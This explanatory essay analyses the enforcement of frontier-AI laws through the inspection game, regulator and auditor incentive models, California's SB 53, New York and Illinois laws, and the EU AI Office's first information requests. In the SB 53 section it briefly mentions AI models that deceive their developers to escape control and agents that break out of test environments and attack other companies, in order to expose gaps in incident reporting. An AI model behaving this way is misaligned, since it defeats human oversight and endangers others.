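Legislatures delegate decisions mainly because an agency can learn things that nobody knew when the law passed. Suppose the right strictness for next year's models is equally likely to turn out to be 3 or 7. A legislature that writes 5 into the statute will be wrong by 2 either way. An agency that can learn the right number before choosing, but always wants a rule one step milder than the legislature does, will choose 2 or 6 and be wrong by only 1, so the legislature does better to delegate. An agency that wanted a rule three steps milder would be wrong by 3, so the legislature should then choose the number itself. Delegation also appeals to legislators because they can take credit for a safety law and leave the unpopular decisions to someone else.

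Economists call this conflict of aims a principal–agent problem. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also arises when governments hand enforcement to private audit firms, which consider their own profits.

A budget cut can weaken a law without any vote on the law itself. In the invented country B, a breach would save a developer $20 million a year, but with yearly inspections the expected loss from a breach was $50 million a year. If legislators cut the agency's staff so that it could inspect each developer only once every four years, the expected loss would fall to $12.5 million a year and the developer would break the law.

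Appointments have a similar effect, because a governor or president can choose an agency head who wants few inspections. The three states limited this risk by giving enforcement to their elected attorneys general. But attorneys general have many other laws to enforce and may prefer cases that voters understand.

Legislatures can also set deadlines and decide who may sue. A deadline for writing detailed rules makes delay obvious, though officials in a hurry may copy what the industry already does. If only the attorney general can sue, no case is brought when that official doesn't act. Letting employees, customers or victims sue adds enforcers at little cost to the budget, but companies will have to fight more weak claims.

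In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for legislators to oversee agencies: looking for problems themselves ("police patrols") and waiting for complaints ("fire alarms"). They argued that legislators sensibly prefer to wait for complaints, which takes less of their time. Agencies can also use complaints to oversee companies. The European Union has introduced confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers under its AI Act, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Waiting for complaints works less well for frontier AI than for most products, because only a few people inside a company may know that it skipped a safety test.

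### The inspection game

An agency chooses how often to inspect, and its choice depends on how often it expects to find violations. The chance of punishment can therefore change, although the compliance condition treats it as fixed. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game.

In the example below, a breach saves the developer $20 million. If the developer is in breach, an inspection always reveals it, stops the harm and leads to a $100 million fine. Each inspection costs the agency $2 million, and the agency counts the harm from a breach it misses as a $10 million loss. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the agency's second, in millions of dollars.

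| | Agency inspects | Agency does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer breaks the rule** | −80, −2 | 20, −10 |

No combination of fixed choices by the developer and the agency is stable. If the developer always complies, the agency saves money by not inspecting. The developer then has reason to break the rule, which gives the agency reason to inspect, which gives the developer reason to comply again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

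- The developer is indifferent when the saving equals the expected fine: 20 = 100*p*, so the agency inspects with probability *p* = 0.2.
- The agency is indifferent when the cost of an inspection equals the expected harm from a missed breach: 2 = 10*r*, so the developer breaks the rule with probability *r* = 0.2.

In general, the inspection rate is *p* = *k*/*F* and the breach rate is *r* = *c*/*h*, where *k* is the developer's cost of compliance, *F* the fine, *c* the cost of an inspection and *h* the harm from a missed breach. The fine affects only the inspection rate. If the legislature doubles the fine to $200 million, the agency needs half as many inspections to keep the developer indifferent between complying and breaking the rule, and the developer breaks it as often as before. George Tsebelis made this argument about crime and policing in 1989.

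| Change | Inspection rate | Breach rate | Chance of a missed breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Fine doubled | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Cost of inspection halved | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Inspecting a compliant developer costs the agency a further $6 million | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Agency commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time | Just over 20% | 0% | 0% |

Compliance depends on the agency's costs and incentives, so cheaper inspections improve compliance where a higher fine doesn't. The fourth row could describe an agency that loses funding whenever it inspects a compliant company with allies in the legislature. Such an agency inspects only when it thinks breaches are common, and the lack of inspections lets them become common.

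In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of equilibrium for training one AI model to answer questions and another to check the answers. In their equilibrium, a larger penalty for bad answers reduces checking and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. They also find that the two models may not settle at the equilibrium, because each keeps reacting to the other. The setting is analogous to regulation, but the results are not evidence about how regulators behave.

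The result changes if the agency can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If the developer believes the rate will stay just above 20 per cent, it always complies. The agency then spends about $0.4 million on average, compared with a loss of $2 million in the mixed equilibrium. A higher fine now helps too, because a fine of $200 million produces full compliance at half the inspection rate.

A commitment to regular inspections is hard to keep because inspections that deter every violation find nothing, and an official looking for savings can call them a waste. To protect the commitment, a legislature can write the inspection rate into the statute, as Illinois did by requiring an audit every year, or fund inspections with a fee on developers that doesn't depend on the yearly budget. California's SB 53 doesn't set an inspection rate.

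Real agencies are probably somewhere between these cases. An agency that watches the same few developers for years can build a reputation for inspecting even when it expects to find nothing, and a cautious company may overestimate its chance of getting caught.

### When regulators cut corners

Alalawi and colleagues add users to the problem. Their model has three large populations:

- **Users** adopt an AI system or refuse it. A safe system is worth 4 to a user, and an unsafe one is worth less, or does harm.
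- **Developers** earn 4 when a user adopts their system. Making it safe costs them 0.5, and a developer of an unsafe system loses 1.5 if the regulator does its job.
- **Regulators** receive funding of 4 when a user adopts the system. Doing the job properly costs 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5.

Alalawi and colleagues call the model evolutionary because members of each population tend to copy peers who are doing better, rather than calculate an optimal strategy.

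In the basic version, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they do the work, so those who skip it always do better. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, because nobody imposes the fine, however large it is. Users still adopt AI if even an unsafe system benefits them, and otherwise refuse it.

Alalawi and colleagues then consider a reward for regulators who catch unsafe developers. Let *x* be the share of users who adopt AI, *y* the share of developers who make it safe, *R* the cost of regulating properly, *v* the cost of punishing and *w* the reward. A regulator gains from doing the job if

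*x*(1 − *y*)(*w* − *v*) > *R*.

If everyone adopts AI, *R* is 0.5 and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, regulators benefit from regulating properly only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Regulators who make developers safe therefore lose their incentive to keep regulating properly. In some simulations the populations cycle, much as in the inspection game, with regulators relaxing when developers behave safely and returning when they don't.

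The third version lets users see each regulator's record and refuse systems that a bad one oversees. A regulator who cuts corners then loses the funding *b* as well, so the condition becomes

*xb* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*w* − *v*) > *R*.

With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, a regulator gains by doing its job even when every developer is already safe. If the cost rises to 5, the regulator loses by doing its job when every developer is safe, because it would spend 5 to keep 4 in funding. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI because evaluators have to compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff.

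The model fits private auditors better than attorneys general. A state has one attorney general, who gets no extra money when more people use chatbots and has no local competitors to copy. Audit firms compete, and a large company buying AI for its staff could reject a report from a careless firm. But most individual users wouldn't know who had audited their chatbot.

They might learn it from journalists. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extends the model with commentators who either investigate or guess. Commentators gain reputation from a correct recommendation and lose it from a wrong one. Suppose a commentator's guesses are wrong half the time, and they gain 2 when right and lose 4 when wrong. They will investigate if this costs less than 3. If nobody follows the recommendations, commentators have no incentive to investigate. Good reporting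 on AI labs is expensive, so commentators may cut corners for the same reasons as regulators.

### How a weak rule can backfire

Enforcement can also fail by falling on the wrong company, as when a weak rule for the specialist firm alone lowers safety in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The simplest version of the model assumes that the developer of the general system acts before the specialist, that revenue rises in proportion to the final product's safety, that each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and that both firms either obey the rule or leave the market. If they split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

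| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the developer stops paying for safety because it knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from. In the paper's own calculation, the firms also bargain over revenue. The developer then takes about 88 per cent of it and the specialist makes no profit, but the final product still ends up at 0.49.

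The loss of safety is tiny in this example, and a minimum of 0.50 or higher could not reduce safety. The third row is more encouraging because each firm would gladly invest more if it could be sure the other would too, and a rule for both gives them that assurance. This is another reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

An agency could produce the second row by accident if its officials prefer cases against small firms that can't afford a long defence, even when the statute covers both kinds of company. The EU currently has the opposite imbalance, because the Commission can act against the developers of general models while the Omnibus has postponed many duties on high-risk uses. In the model, regulating only the developer can improve safety, but it may improve it less than regulating both.

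### The first year of California's law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts developers, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check their claims.

Much of the law's strictness was still undecided in November. Ziosi and her co-authors list open questions about which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They expect the first choices to shape California's approach for years. They also think the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

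The second problem is severe, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident generally apply only after serious harm has happened. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company will often fall outside all four.

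When an incident qualifies, the developer has to report the date, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and give a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't give the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, the power to demand a follow-up. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a developer that assesses less has less to disclose. In the inspection game, an inspection always reveals a breach, but California's officials may not learn enough from these reports to know where to look.

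The governor has since told the state's Government Operations Agency, in Executive Order N-9-26, to recommend amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. The Institute for Law & AI proposes going further by letting the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, send in outside experts and add new kinds of reportable incidents by regulation. Letting the office add incidents would reverse the legislature's approach in 2025, when it removed the attorney general's authority to update the law's coverage. The governor's order only asks for recommendations, so the legislature would have to vote on any of these changes.

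No investigation or fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026. The state doesn't appear to have published a separate budget or staff count for the law, so it is hard to estimate how likely officials would be to discover a breach.

New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet because their laws aren't in force. When Governor Hochul signed New York's law, her office announced a new unit to assess large developers and report every year. The unit will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The Transparency Coalition notes that the only widely recognised framework for managing AI risk comes from NIST and is voluntary, so auditors in Illinois may have to use standards that California's working groups are only starting to write.

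### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. It first used its investigatory power later that month, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates these requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

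The Commission sent two sets of requests, the first about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It hasn't named the recipients of that set, but Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

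Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, this term means a company may decline to answer. But Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding, and the requests warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments for such tests so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it.

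These powers are much stronger than California's, where the maximum fine is $1 million. Fines in the EU can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. If skipping safety tests saved it €150 million, the maximum fine would deter it once the chance of punishment exceeded one in four. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents.

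As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model developer under the act. This is weak evidence of leniency, because four months is a short time for a case that might end in court, and better evidence that the office has begun to inspect. In September, however, nobody outside the office could tell how often it planned to inspect. In the inspection game, knowing this is what would deter a developer.

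Some European organisations wanted regulators to do more than make requests. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". A Commission official spoke instead of a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Such threats raise the cost of punishing a developer (*v* in Alalawi and colleagues' model) and so make enforcement less attractive.

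In 2025 the Commission's website listed more than 125 staff at the AI Office, though they also worked on research and industrial policy. A panel of 60 independent scientists now supports the office and national authorities. But Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, cite research describing the EU's AI bodies as under-resourced for the amount of evidence the act expects them to handle.

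### Who picks and pays the auditor

Private auditors can make up for a shortage of public inspectors, but they depend for income on whoever hires them, which in Illinois is the developer they audit. In a hypothetical case, an audit firm finds a serious breach at a client worth $2.5 million over five years. An honest report carries a 40 per cent chance of losing the client, for an expected loss of $1 million. A false report carries a 5 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost the firm $10 million in other business, for an expected loss of $0.5 million. The firm therefore expects to lose less by filing a false report. If the state rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 15 per cent, the expected loss from a false report would rise to $1.5 million, more than the loss from an honest one.

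The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal as an example of what happens to those who fail. But the example supports the opposite view at least as well, because Andersen had a great deal to lose and still approved Enron's accounts.

The best evidence on how auditors' pay affects their reports comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard,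 and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone. It is also easier for a second inspector to repeat a chimney measurement than to check a judgement about whether an AI developer followed its safety framework.

Access matters as much as money. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an AI company decides how much outsiders can inspect and how much harm to prevent. Its customers can monitor the product, but they have less reason to if they can't easily switch suppliers. The company meets the visible requirement exactly but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

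| Setting | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent right to audit | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent right to audit | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent right to audit | 0% |

The last figure depends on a very strong right to audit, and nobody should expect real audits to remove all harm. But the model shows why it matters who grants the auditor access, since a company can narrow access that it chose to grant but not access that the law gives the auditor. Illinois is in between because its law gives auditors access but lets developers restrict how auditors use it.

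Accreditation, through California's register or the licences that Virginia's legislators may consider in early 2027, determines who may carry out audits. It could prevent a developer's next-door neighbour from doing one, which an Illinois senator worried about, and the threat of losing a licence encourages auditors to be careful. It will do little to make auditors independent if developers still choose among the licensed firms and reward the lenient ones.

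The main argument for private auditors is that expertise is scarce and mostly outside government. The Carnegie report illustrates how small the field is. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California office that receives incident reports. A state that used only its own staff for audits might wait years to hire them. Audit firms can work for several states and developers, which spreads the cost of specialists. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments both build their own capacity and subsidise promising evaluators, and that evaluators register their planned tests in advance so that others can judge how thorough the testing was.

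States could keep using private auditors without letting developers choose them. A state could assign auditors from a register, pay them from a fund financed by all large developers, and repeat a few audits each year. This would require more audit firms than developers, or at least enough that the state could leave out a bad one, and developers would have less control over who sees their confidential material. Illinois has until 2028 to decide whether to try such a system.
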